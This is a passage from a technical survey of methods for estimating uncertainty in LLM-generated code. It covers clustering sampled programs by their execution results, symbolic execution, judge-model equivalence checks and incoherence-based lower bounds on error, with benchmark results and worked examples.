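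A timeout is harder to interpret, because one program may be stuck in an endless loop while another is slowly approaching the right answer. Ren and colleagues never count two timeouts as agreement. They illustrate the drawback with a HumanEval problem about counting the *n*-digit numbers that start or end with 1. The model kept writing a program that checks every number in turn. The logic is right, but for large *n* the program exceeds the five-second limit, so the method assigns high uncertainty to a solution on which the samples agree.

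Comparing decimal results requires some tolerance because computers store most decimal numbers only approximately. In Python, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. Two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore differ in the last digit. Allamanis and Yin count two such numbers as equal if they are very close. However, this doesn't always sort results into separate groups, because the first result may be close to the second and the second to the third when the first and third are too far apart. Rounding every result first solves that problem but separates close numbers that fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

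Programs that use randomness are the hardest to group, since one that shuffles a list can return different outputs for the same input. Allamanis and Yin exclude such programs. Fixing the random seed makes each program's output repeatable, but the outputs of two equivalent programs will still differ if they use the random numbers in a different order.

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* reports that exact matching put valid programs in different groups on BigCodeBench, where some tasks involve random operations, changes to files or several acceptable outputs. Grouping programs by which conditions of the request they satisfied gave an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.84 for exact matching on contest problems with the same model and temperature.

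### The chance of missing a difference

Suppose that two programs give different results on a share δ of inputs. A randomly drawn input fails to reveal the difference with probability 1 − δ. If the inputs are independent, the probability that all *m* of them fail is

$$\Pr[\text{false merge}] = (1-\delta)^m$$

| Share of inputs affected (δ) | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
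| 50% | 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.35 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | < 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

It takes 299 inputs to have at most a 5% chance of missing a difference that affects 1% of inputs. Ravuri and Amarasinghe argue that a few hundred are enough in practice, because most real bugs affect a sizeable share of inputs.

That share depends on how the inputs are produced. In the median example, behaviours A (correct) and B (returns the upper middle value) differ on every list of even length whose two middle values differ. If half of the random lists have even length, δ is close to 0.5, and ten inputs will almost certainly reveal the difference. If the generator produces only lists of odd length, δ is 0 and no number of inputs will help. A and B then merge into one group of nine programs, leaving C on its own, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to

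$$-(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.33$$

The largest group's share rises from 0.6 to 0.9, although a third of its programs are wrong. A false merge therefore makes the model look more certain and hides wrong programs among right ones.

### How much the inputs matter in practice

Most of the benefit seems to come from the first few inputs. When Ren and colleagues went from 4 inputs to 20, their AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.78. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* found no further gain between 10 and 1,000 inputs, but it tested this on only 50 problems, so a small gain would be hard to detect. Valentin and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o's samples disagreed on problems where at least some of its programs were wrong. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 raised this rate from 68% to 74% on MBPP and from 66% to 72% on HumanEval. This pattern follows from the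 formula if most differences are common and a few are rare.

Good seed inputs help more than a larger number of inputs. Like Valentin and colleagues, *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (May 2026) normally starts from a benchmark's own test inputs, which a user with a new request would not have. It also tested a version without these seeds, in which rules infer each parameter's type from the code or, failing that, from parameter names and hints in the request, and the fuzzer then draws generic values of that type. For each benchmark, the table gives the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini with the score that lost more without seeds.

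| Benchmark | With seeds | Without seeds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0.752 | 0.711 | 0.041 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.844 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
| HumanEval-X, Python | 0.757 | 0.704 | 0.053 |
| HumanEval-X, Java | 0.748 | 0.725 | 0.023 |
| HumanEval-X, C++ | 0.796 | 0.709 | 0.087 |

The scores remain useful without seeds, but the lower figures obtained that way are a better guide to what a user can expect. Randomness in the fuzzing matters much less. Repeating it with three different random starting points changed the AUROC on LiveCodeBench by only a few thousandths.

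The same paper evaluates its seeded inputs on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, using samples from four models. About 95% of the inputs were distinct. At least one sample ran without crashing on 85% to 90% of the inputs, while the other 10% to 15% crashed every sample and revealed little. Overall, 20% to 27% of runs crashed. The inputs reached 92% to 94% of the lines in the sampled programs and 87% to 89% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take at a decision.

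Inputs with high coverage can still fail to separate right programs from wrong ones. In the median example, [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 3, 4] can together cover every line of the program that doesn't sort, yet it gives the right answer for both.

### Functional clustering

Ravuri and Amarasinghe call their version of the procedure functional clustering. For each LiveCodeBench problem, they drew 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The confidence score is the largest group's share of the samples. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system returns any program from that group, and otherwise it abstains. The idea is that correct programs all belong to one group, while random mistakes scatter over many small ones.

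The evaluation started with 219 problems and excluded seven that accept several different outputs. On the remaining 212, a single random sample was right 35% of the time. Always returning a program from the largest group, with no threshold, raised this to 51%. At least one of the 100 samples was right on 69% of the problems, so the largest group was often wrong even when a correct program was available.

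Adding a threshold reduced the errors much further. Ravuri and Amarasinghe report that the error rate among returned answers fell from about 65% to 2%, and to 0% when the system answered only 15.6% of the problems. The thresholds come from Ravuri's longer account (2025), *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering*.

| Confidence threshold | Permitted error rate | Problems answered correctly |
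|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0% | 33 (15.6%) |
| 0.45 | 1% | 54 (25.5%) |
| 0.34 | 2% | 78 (36.8%) |

These error rates look better than they are. They are apparently shares of all 212 problems, not of the answers returned. Permitting 1% raised the number of correct answers from 33 to 54, so it must have let in at least one wrong answer, and one in 55 is 1.8%. By the same reasoning, the 2% setting let in three or four wrong answers alongside the 78 correct ones, so 4% to 5% of the returned answers were wrong. Ravuri and Amarasinghe also chose the thresholds on the same problems they used to measure the errors. Even if they had used separate problems, 33 correct answers out of 33 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

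A comparison of single models is easier to interpret. Each model's threshold is set so that the system still answers as many problems correctly as a single sample would, and errors are explicitly reported as a share of all problems.

| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.8% | 32.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.5% | 33.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.0% | 54.0% | 9.5% |
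| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 63.1% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 21.7% | 78.3% | 12.3% |

Every model gave far fewer wrong answers without losing any right ones. But about one in seven of the answers that GPT-4.1-mini still returned were wrong, as were more than one in three of Claude 3 Haiku's.

On HumanEval, GPT-4o alone solved 84.9% of the problems, and with functional clustering at the 2% setting it solved 85.2%. The thresholds for HumanEval ranged from 0.70 to 0.84, well above those for LiveCodeBench, so a threshold chosen on one set of problems may be unsafe on another. Only four wrong programs passed the threshold, and Ravuri and Amarasinghe traced all four to misunderstood requests. One request was to sort integers by the sum of their digits, but it did not specify how to handle the digits of a negative number. After the researchers added one clarifying sentence to each request, the model solved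 all four with high confidence.

They also read the programs for the LiveCodeBench problems where the largest group was wrong and sorted the failures by cause. The totals they report imply these counts:

| Cause | Problems |
|---|---|
| Valid approach, but too slow | 52 |
| Wrong algorithm | 17 |
| Overlooked a constraint in the request | 14 |
| Incomplete program, such as a missing final print | 12 |
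| One-line slip, such as `<` for `<=` | 10 |

The system's most confident errors were overlooked constraints. Removing the 14 problems with these errors raised the number it could answer without error from 33 to 54, and also removing the 17 problems with a wrong algorithm raised it to 78. Removing only the problems with one-line slips, or only those with incomplete programs, left the number at 33.

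Ravuri and Amarasinghe conclude that the remaining mistakes come from misinterpreted requests and that random errors are effectively gone. Misinterpretation explains the overlooked constraints better than the wrong algorithms, since a model can understand a problem and still choose a method that doesn't solve it. Random errors are effectively gone only at high confidence. Slips and incomplete programs formed the largest group on about 20 problems, so careless mistakes do not always fall into different groups.

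The slow programs also complicate the fall from 65% to 2%, part of which probably reflects a change in what counts as an error. Slow programs counted as failures in the original 65%, where they make up about 24 percentage points. With the other four categories removed, the system could supposedly return all 107 remaining correct answers without an error, even though the 52 problems with slow programs were still in the set. Either every slow group had a lower confidence than every correct one, which is unlikely, or slow programs no longer counted as errors.

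## Can equivalence be judged without running the programs?

Running programs shows how they behave only on the inputs tested, and it requires a working environment. A database query may need private data, and a function may import a library that the sandbox lacks. Symbolic execution needs no test inputs because it analyzes many inputs at once. A judge model is a language model that reads two programs and classifies them as functionally equivalent or not. It needs neither test inputs nor a sandbox.

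### How symbolic execution compares two programs

Symbolic execution gives a program symbols in place of actual values and works out what the program would do with them. Take two programs from the median example, the correct one (A) and the one that returns the upper middle value when the count is even (B). A comparison on lists of two numbers has four steps:

1. Make the input symbolic. The list becomes [a, b], where a and b can be any integers.
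2. Follow every path. To sort the list, each program has to compare a with b, so the tool explores both possibilities and records what must be true for each, a ≤ b on one path and a > b on the other. The conditions collected along a path are its *path condition*.
3. Write the output in terms of the symbols. When a ≤ b, program A returns (a + b)/2 and program B returns b.
4. Search for an input that separates the programs. A constraint solver, which is software that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, looks for an a and b such that

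$$a \le b \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a+b}{2} \neq b$$

Any a smaller than b will do. For [0, 1], A returns 0.5 and B returns 1, so the programs are not equivalent.

If the solver can show that no such input exists on any path, the programs agree on every list of two integers, which no finite number of tests could establish. The method is also good at finding rare differences. If one program treats 123,456,789 as a special case, random inputs will almost never reveal it, but the number appears in a path condition, so the solver can supply it as an input.

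The main difficulty is the number of paths. Ten different numbers can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and a sorting routine may follow a different path for each. A loop can add a new path every time it repeats. Tools therefore stop at some depth or after some time, and they miss any difference beyond that point. For example, the median program that doesn't sort (C) returns the average of two numbers, just as A does. The two programs first differ on lists of three. For instance, when b < a ≤ c, A returns a and C returns b. A search that stopped at lists of two would wrongly merge them.

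### Symbolic grouping in practice

Sharma and David used symbolic execution to group programs, then computed an uncertainty score from the groups. They drew five samples per problem from two older models, GPT-3.5 and CodeGen, on LiveCodeBench. They checked each pair of samples with CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool for Python, and grouped the two together unless it found, within ten seconds, an input on which they behaved differently. Each invalid program got its own group.

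Sharma and David require the symbolic traces of equivalent programs to match. They explain matching traces as the absence of an input on which the programs diverge, and CrossHair searched for such an input in their experiments. However, they define a symbolic trace as a path condition together with expressions for all the variables that the program uses on that path. Taken literally, this definition would treat many equivalent programs as different. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop returns the same result as one that computes n(n + 1)/2 directly, but the two have different variables and paths. This problem affects the written definition more than the reported results.

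Their score also differs from ordinary entropy. For the groups $c$ with probabilities $p(c \mid x)$, the paper gives it as

$$-\sum_c \log p(c \mid x)$$

The usual entropy formula multiplies each logarithm by the group's probability, so rare groups barely affect the result. This score omits that weighting, so rare groups affect it greatly. In the paper's example, three CodeGen programs behave in three different ways and have probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The score is 7.4 with logarithms to base 10, which indicates high uncertainty, while ordinary entropy would be about 0.005 nats, close to complete certainty. The score therefore depends strongly on the number of groups and cannot be compared with the entropies in other papers.

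To test the score, Sharma and David calculated its Pearson correlation with the share of the benchmark's tests that the model's top answer passed. A Pearson correlation of −1 or 1 means that two quantities have an exact linear relationship, and 0 means that they have none. A good uncertainty score should have a strongly negative correlation. The table shows the results on the 239 easy problems. The last row is a confidence score, so its correlation should be positive.

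| Score | GPT-3.5 | CodeGen |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic groups, weighted by token probability | −0.56 | −0.24 |
| Symbolic groups, all samples weighted equally | −0.51 | −0.31 |
| NLI groups | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Probability of the top answer | 0.17 | 0.02 |

For GPT-3.5, the correlation stayed near −0.5 on medium and hard problems, even though the average share of tests passed fell from 47% on easy problems to 25% on medium ones and 18% on hard ones. Weighting the samples by token probability made little difference. A score based on mutual information, also computed over symbolic groups, had a weaker correlation of about −0.2.

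A correlation of −0.56 is much better than NLI grouping achieves, but it explains only about 31% of the variation in correctness (0.56 squared). Some of the correlation may also have little to do with symbolic execution. Because every invalid program forms its own group, a model that often writes broken code gets a high uncertainty score and also fails the tests. A syntax checker could detect those failures without comparing any programs.

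### What a timeout does to the groups

Sharma and David count a timeout as equivalence, so timeouts sometimes merge programs that behave differently. Timeouts are most likely when programs are complicated, and hard problems tend to need complicated programs. The method may therefore understate uncertainty on the problems where mistakes are common.

One timeout can affect more than two programs, because the algorithm treats equivalence as transitive. If it judges P equivalent to Q and Q equivalent to R, it puts all three together, even if CrossHair has found an input that separates P from R. Suppose that five samples really form one group of three and one of two. There are six comparisons between the groups, and a single timeout among them is enough to merge everything. If each comparison has an independent 10% chance of timing out, the probability of a merge is

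$$1 - 0.9^6 = 0.47$$

With twelve samples in two groups of six, there are 36 such comparisons and the probability rises to 98%. Drawing more samples normally makes an uncertainty estimate more reliable, but here it also creates more opportunities for a false merge.

Giving the tool more time helps, but it makes the comparisons considerably slower. Five samples make ten pairs, which take up to 100 seconds at ten seconds each. Twelve samples make 66 pairs, which at 30 seconds each could take 33 minutes for a single problem if the comparisons ran one after another. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, whose co-authors include Sharma and David, cites the substantial computation symbolic execution requires as a reason for running the programs instead.

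### Five grouping methods compared

A comparison by Wei and colleagues in March 2026 was much less favourable to symbolic grouping. They drew twelve programs per LiveCodeBench problem from recent open models, grouped them in five ways, and correlated the resulting entropy with the average share of hidden tests that the twelve programs passed. The five methods were:

- an NLI model
- distance between code embeddings
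- CodeBLEU
- CrossHair, with up to 30 seconds per pair
- running the programs on inputs written by Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open code model

Running the programs gave the strongest correlation for all four models in the comparison. Wei and colleagues tested this method on a wider set of seven models, and the correlation ranged from −0.60 to −0.74. NLI, embeddings and symbolic execution generally gave much weaker correlations. CodeBLEU's correlation was also weaker, which Wei and colleagues attribute to changes that alter a program's behaviour but leave its control structure intact.

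They give two reasons why symbolic execution did poorly. First, it often exceeded the time limit on complex programs and then had to declare them equivalent. Second, the tool had no specification of which inputs were valid. A contest problem may state that n is at least 1, but this condition doesn't appear in the code, so CrossHair may try a negative number as the length of an array and split two correct programs that handle it differently. Somebody usually has to write these conditions, called preconditions, by hand for each problem. Symbolic grouping can therefore produce false merges when the search is too slow and false splits when it explores invalid inputs, even on the same problem.

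Sharma and David's correlation of about −0.5 with the same tool and benchmark is harder to explain. Their time limit was shorter, so the time limit alone cannot explain the difference. Their programs were short, averaging 13 lines on easy problems and 22 on hard ones, and newer models may write longer programs that are harder to analyse. Wei and colleagues also consider only programs with valid syntax, which removes the easy signal from broken code. The two papers also use different formulas for the score and different measures of correctness. Neither paper tests these explanations.

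The comparison may also somewhat favour running the programs, because Wei and colleagues measure correctness by running them too. If CrossHair finds a real difference on a rare input that the hidden tests don't cover, both programs can still pass every test, and correctly separating them then looks like unnecessary uncertainty. This matters to anyone who cares about rare failures, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

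### Asking a judge model

Bouchard and colleagues replace the symbolic tool with a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is prompted to classify two programs as "Equivalent" or "Not Equivalent" based on whether they would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. The same procedure works for Python, Java and SQL, and doesn't require the programs to be runnable.

The grouping is greedy, meaning it assigns one program at a time and never revises an earlier decision. The model's original answer starts the first group and becomes its representative. The judge then compares each sample with the representatives of the existing groups. The sample joins a group if it matches that group's representative, and otherwise starts a new group and represents it. This takes ten comparisons when all ten samples match the original answer, and 55 when all eleven programs differ.

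Bouchard and colleagues derive three confidence scores from the judge's decisions, where $m$ is the number of samples besides the original answer:

- *Functional equivalence rate* is the share of the $m$ samples that the judge considers equivalent to the original answer.
- *Functional entropy* is the discrete semantic entropy of all $m+1$ programs over the judge's groups, rescaled to a confidence between 0 and 1.
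- *Functional sets confidence* uses only the number of groups, $|\mathcal{C}|$, and equals $(m+1-|\mathcal{C}|)/m$.

In the median example, suppose one of the six correct programs is the original answer and the other nine programs are the samples. Five of the nine are equivalent to it, so the equivalence rate is 5/9, or 0.56. The entropy-based confidence is 0.61, and with three groups the sets confidence is 7/9, or 0.78. If the original answer were instead one of the three programs that return the upper middle value, the equivalence rate would be 2/9, or 0.22. The other two scores would stay the same, because they describe the whole set of programs and not the answer the user sees.

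The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the five models.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional equivalence rate | 0.83–0.87 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.66–0.78 |
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Functional sets confidence | 0.83–0.86 | 0.62–0.70 | 0.68–0.84 |

One of these three judge-based scores had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language, though having three scores made it more likely that one would come first. Functional entropy alone beat all the token-based, similarity-based and self-assessment scores in nine combinations and tied with the best of them in a tenth. The judge-based scores have a clear advantage on Python, where functional entropy beat the best of the other scores for every model, by between 0.01 and 0.08. Their advantage on Java is doubtful. A judge-based score came first for three of the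 five models there, but for two of those three the margin was below 0.005, which is too small to be meaningful with 386 problems.

Functional entropy was well calibrated on Python, with an expected calibration error of 0.04 to 0.15 without any adjustment. On SQL, its error was 0.07 to 0.19, compared with 0.51 to 0.76 for embedding similarity. On Java, the lowest token negentropy was better calibrated than functional entropy for every model.

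### How often the judge is wrong

Bouchard and colleagues looked for false merges by running the programs that the judge had put in the same group. They call a group pure if all its members produce the same results, and they count only groups with at least two members. For Python, they used 444 problems whose outputs were easy to compare. They checked the most and the least accurate model in each language.

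| Language | Model that wrote the programs | Groups checked | Pure groups | Equivalent programs split off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 560 | 96.1% | 10.3% |
| Python | GPT-4o-mini | 616 | 96.1% | 17.9% |
| SQL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 487 | 96.7% | up to 45.1% |
| SQL | GPT-4o-mini | 303 | 93.1% | up to 42.4% |

The Python purity figures exclude groups in which a program crashed. Including those groups lowers the figures slightly, to 94.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 93.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

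Purity can be high even if the judge is bad at spotting differences. If a model solves a problem every time, all its samples behave alike and any grouping of them is pure. The Python result for GPT-4o-mini is more informative, because the model solved only about half of the benchmark's Python problems and its samples' behavior varied more.

The SQL purity figures are weaker evidence because the benchmark reports only whether a query matches the reference result, so two queries that are wrong in different ways count as behaving the same. GPT-4o-mini got 21% of queries right. Even if those correct queries were spread randomly across problems, two queries would have the same outcome 67% of the time (0.21² + 0.79²). The actual figure for two answers to the same problem must be higher, because the model fails some problems every time. A judge that merged queries carelessly could therefore still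 score well on this measure.

The last column of the table shows the rate of false splits. For Python, Bouchard and colleagues collected the programs with identical outputs, found the judge's group that contained most of them, and counted the rest as misplaced. For SQL, they did the same with all the correct queries for a problem. These rates are upper limits, because programs that agree on every test may still differ on some other input, in which case the judge was right to separate them.

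False splits can make a consistent model look quite unsure. Suppose eleven programs are all equivalent, but the judge separates two of them from the rest, which is close to the Python rate for GPT-4o-mini. The entropy-based confidence falls from 1 to 0.80 if the two share a group and to 0.75 if each has its own. If the judge separates five, which is close to the SQL rates, the confidence falls to 0.71 if the five share a group and to 0.41 if each has its own.

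Bouchard and colleagues consider these errors tolerable because they make the system too cautious rather than too confident, and because the AUROC remained high. But the errors would lower the AUROC if the judge split correct programs more often than wrong ones, and a high AUROC doesn't show how much higher it would have been with perfect grouping. Regrouping the same samples by running them and comparing the two AUROCs would test this directly, but the paper doesn't do so. The false splits may also partly explain the good calibration on SQL, because when a model is right only 21% of the time, lowering its confidence tends to bring that confidence closer to its success rate.

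### How much depends on the judge

Changing the judge had a modest effect in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, every AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its original value. With GPT-4o-mini, AUROC fell by up to 0.03 for functional entropy and up to 0.07 for the equivalence rate. The equivalence rate probably fell more because it depends on individual decisions, whereas functional entropy depends on a whole set of groups, over which errors partly average out.

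The order in which the judge receives the samples matters little. Bouchard and colleagues reshuffled the samples ten times on 100 problems for each combination of model and language, and the AUROC typically varied by 0.02 to 0.04. The equivalence rate also varied, even though it doesn't depend on the order, so some of this variation comes from the judge giving different answers to the same question.

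Another May 2026 experiment, in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, found judge-based grouping far less useful. It calculated semantic entropy over groups formed by a language model, also on LiveCodeBench with ten samples per problem. Two of its models also appear in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison.

| Model that wrote the programs | AUROC in *Using Semantic Distance* | AUROC in Bouchard and colleagues |
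|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The models solved a similar share of the problems in both papers, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. The temperature was lower in *Using Semantic Distance* (0.6 against 1.0), which makes samples agree more. But the paper's own scores, based on running the same samples, reached 0.79 or more for these two models, so the samples did contain useful disagreement. Those scores also take into account how often two programs differ, which gives them an advantage over plain entropy. Even so, much of the gap probably comes from how the judge was set up. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, a weaker judge lowered the score by only a few hundredths, so the wording of the question or the grouping procedure is a more likely cause than the judge's ability. Anyone who adopts the method should check a sample of the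 judge's decisions by running the programs, rather than assume the published accuracy will carry over.

Judging costs less than sampling when the sampled model is expensive, but more when it is cheap. For GPT-4o on Python, ten samples cost 3.6 cents per problem and the judge added 0.2 to 1 cent. Ten Python samples from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cost about 0.5 cents, but judging them cost 0.9 to 5 cents. Five samples give nearly the same AUROC as ten, usually within 0.02, and need at most 15 comparisons.

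Bouchard and colleagues prefer running the programs when reliable tests and a suitable environment are available, and recommend the judge otherwise. They also suggest combining the two, using the judge to form initial groups and a few generated tests to check its uncertain decisions.

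## What does disagreement between two programs prove?

If every input has exactly one right output, then when two sampled programs return different outputs for the same input, at least one of them must be wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether both are. But a model whose samples often disagree must often be wrong, and *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the amount of disagreement sets a minimum for the model's error rate.

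### Error and incoherence

For a given request, let $f^*$ be the function that a correct program computes, and let $Y$ and $Y'$ be two programs sampled independently from the model. One way to define error and disagreement is over all inputs at once:

$$E_{\text{all}} = \Pr[f_Y \neq f^*] \qquad I_{\text{all}} = \Pr[f_Y \neq f_{Y'}]$$

Here a single wrong output anywhere makes a program wrong, so $E_{\text{all}}$ is 1 minus the model's pass@1 on that request. Because of Rice's theorem, no algorithm can calculate these quantities for every set of programs. Valentin and colleagues therefore also define them for one random input $Z$:

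$$E = \Pr[f_Y(Z) \neq f^*(Z)] \qquad I = \Pr[f_Y(Z) \neq f_{Y'}(Z)]$$

$I$ is the *incoherence*, the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a random input. Estimating it requires only running programs, while estimating $E$ also requires an oracle.

The two kinds of definition can give very different numbers. Suppose half of a model's samples crash on an empty list, the other half handle it correctly, and one input in 1,000 is an empty list. Then $I_{\text{all}}$ is 0.5, but $I$ is 0.0005. The random-input versions describe how often a problem would show up in real use, provided the inputs resemble real ones.

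### The bound and its proof

Take any two programs and any input. If both programs return the right output, their outputs are the same. They can differ only if at least one of them is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong, and each of those is $E$. Therefore

$$I \le E + E = 2E$$

The error is at least half the incoherence. The same argument works for all inputs at once, so $I_{\text{all}} \le 2E_{\text{all}}$.

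This proof makes no use of the fact that the samples are independent. Independence gives a somewhat stronger result, because two independent samples are both right with probability $(1-E_{\text{all}})^2$, and they can differ only when this does not happen:

$$I_{\text{all}} \le 1-(1-E_{\text{all}})^2, \quad\text{so}\quad E_{\text{all}} \ge 1-\sqrt{1-I_{\text{all}}}$$

The improvement is small when samples rarely disagree and large when they often do. If no two samples ever behave the same, the simple bound implies that the model is wrong at least half the time, and the stronger one that it is always wrong.

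In the median example, six of ten samples are correct (A), three return the upper middle value (B) and one doesn't sort (C). If these shares are the model's true probabilities, two random samples behave the same with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. They behave differently with probability 0.54, so the error must be at least 0.27, or 0.32 by the stronger bound. The true error is 0.40.

The same calculation for single inputs gives lower numbers, since some inputs hide some of the mistakes:

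| Test input | Probability that two samples differ | Minimum error (half of that) | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| [4, 1, 3, 2] | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

### What the bound leaves open

Disagreement proves error, but wrong programs can also agree. If all ten samples returned the upper middle value, the incoherence would be 0 even though every program would be wrong. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives a real case from MBPP, where the task was to find the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Every program Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote returned the largest number, but the benchmark's tests expect the largest integer.

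Incoherence therefore gives a lower bound on the error but no upper bound. Two random samples differ with probability 0.18 if nine in ten are right, and also if nine in ten make the same mistake and the rest are right. The lower bound is 0.09 in both cases, but the true error is 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

Disagreement also doesn't show which program is wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) ran programs by four models on HumanEval+ and picked one from the largest group that behaved alike. When all four programs behaved alike, the chosen program passed the tests 95% of the time. On the 17 problems where they split, it still passed 53% of the time.

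Valentin and colleagues write that detecting errors through incoherence never produces false positives. This is true of the model's behaviour on a request, because if any two samples disagree, the model sometimes gets that request wrong. But the particular program that the user receives may still be correct. A detector would rightly flag the median request, yet a random sample for it is right 60% of the time.

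The claim also depends on each input having only one right output. Suppose the request is to return any two numbers from a list that add up to 10, and the list is [1, 9, 4, 6]. If one program returns 1 and 9 and another returns 4 and 6, both are right, and their disagreement is a false positive.

The experiments could not have revealed cases where two programs return different outputs and both are right, because they count an output as right only if it matches that of the benchmark's reference solution. Fuzzing can also produce inputs that the request doesn't cover, for which no output is clearly right or wrong.

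### How many programs the guarantees require

Valentin and colleagues give two sample sizes, both in terms of a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. To estimate the incoherence to within $\varepsilon$, the number of draws needed is

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} \right\rceil$$

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent draws is likely to stray from the true value. To detect whether there is any disagreement at all, far fewer draws are enough:

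$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

As with test inputs that miss a difference, $N$ draws all miss an incoherence of $\varepsilon$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. This must not exceed the failure probability $\delta$, which is 0.05 in the table.

| Tolerance | Draws to estimate incoherence | Draws to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 59 |
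| 0.01 | 18,445 | 299 |

In Valentin and colleagues' algorithms, each draw uses two new programs and one new input. So for a single request, estimating incoherence to within 0.05 would take 1,476 programs, and detecting it would take 118.

An estimate of 0.54 from 738 draws would mean, with 95% confidence, that the incoherence is at least 0.49 and the error at least 0.245. If 59 draws show no disagreement, the incoherence is probably at most 0.05, but this puts no upper limit on the error. A model that always makes the same mistake would pass with any number of draws, so Valentin and colleagues claim too much when they describe the detection method as a way to certify that a model generates correct programs.

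Sampling programs takes a lot of compute, so the experiments simplify these algorithms by generating only ten programs per task and picking two of the ten at random for each of 1,000 inputs. The guarantees then apply to those ten programs, not to the model they came from. Suppose the model produces a certain wrong behaviour 5% of the time. There is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of the ten programs has it, in which case testing more inputs can't reveal it. If each of the 1,000 inputs got a newly sampled pair instead, the behaviour would almost certainly appear, unless it affected very few inputs.

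Ten programs form 45 pairs, and each input goes to only one pair, so each pair is compared on about 20 of the 1,000 inputs. If nine programs are right and the tenth fails on 1% of inputs, there is about a one-in-six chance that no comparison reveals the failure. Running all ten programs on every input would make that chance negligible. Reusing programs also means that a tenth of the comparisons pair a program with itself, which lowers the estimated disagreement rate by a tenth on average. In the median example, 27 of the 45 pairs disagree, a rate of 0.60, but including the self-comparisons gives 0.54. This makes the minimum error slightly too low, which is safer than too high.

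Richter and Papadakis apply the detection formula to programs instead of pairs. They calculate that about 300 samples must all agree before we can be 95% confident that the next sample has less than a 1% chance of behaving differently. They estimate that drawing that many samples for each of the 378 tasks in MBPP+ would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten samples per task.

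### What the experiment found

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models from six companies, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran the models at a temperature of 0.6 on 426 hand-checked MBPP tasks and the 164 HumanEval tasks. The table gives averages over the 16 models.

| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 30% | 11% |
| Mean incoherence | 12% | 6% |
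| Tasks with errors on which samples disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Mean error on tasks with no disagreement | 19% | 5% |
| Rank correlation between error and incoherence across tasks | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Disagreement revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. This is a share of tasks, including those on which only a few of the ten programs were wrong, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of incorrect programs.

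Mean error must be at least half the mean incoherence, but the actual error was much higher than this minimum. Half the mean incoherence was 6% on MBPP, a fifth of the mean error, and about 3% on HumanEval, roughly a quarter of the mean error there. Incoherence is therefore more useful as a warning than as an estimate of how often a model is wrong.

When the samples all agreed, errors were less common but still frequent, especially on MBPP. Some of the MBPP errors may come from the tasks or tests rather than the models. Mean error was 30% for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that many errors have a shared cause, such as vague requests or fuzzed inputs that the requests don't cover. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some requests may be ambiguous and some reference solutions wrong.

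### More samples and higher temperatures

Valentin and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o with different numbers of samples. Among tasks with errors, the detection rate is the share on which the samples disagreed.

| Samples per task | Detection rate, MBPP | Detection rate, HumanEval | Cost, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 72% | 70% | $8.81 |
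| 25 | 77% | 83% | $22.03 |
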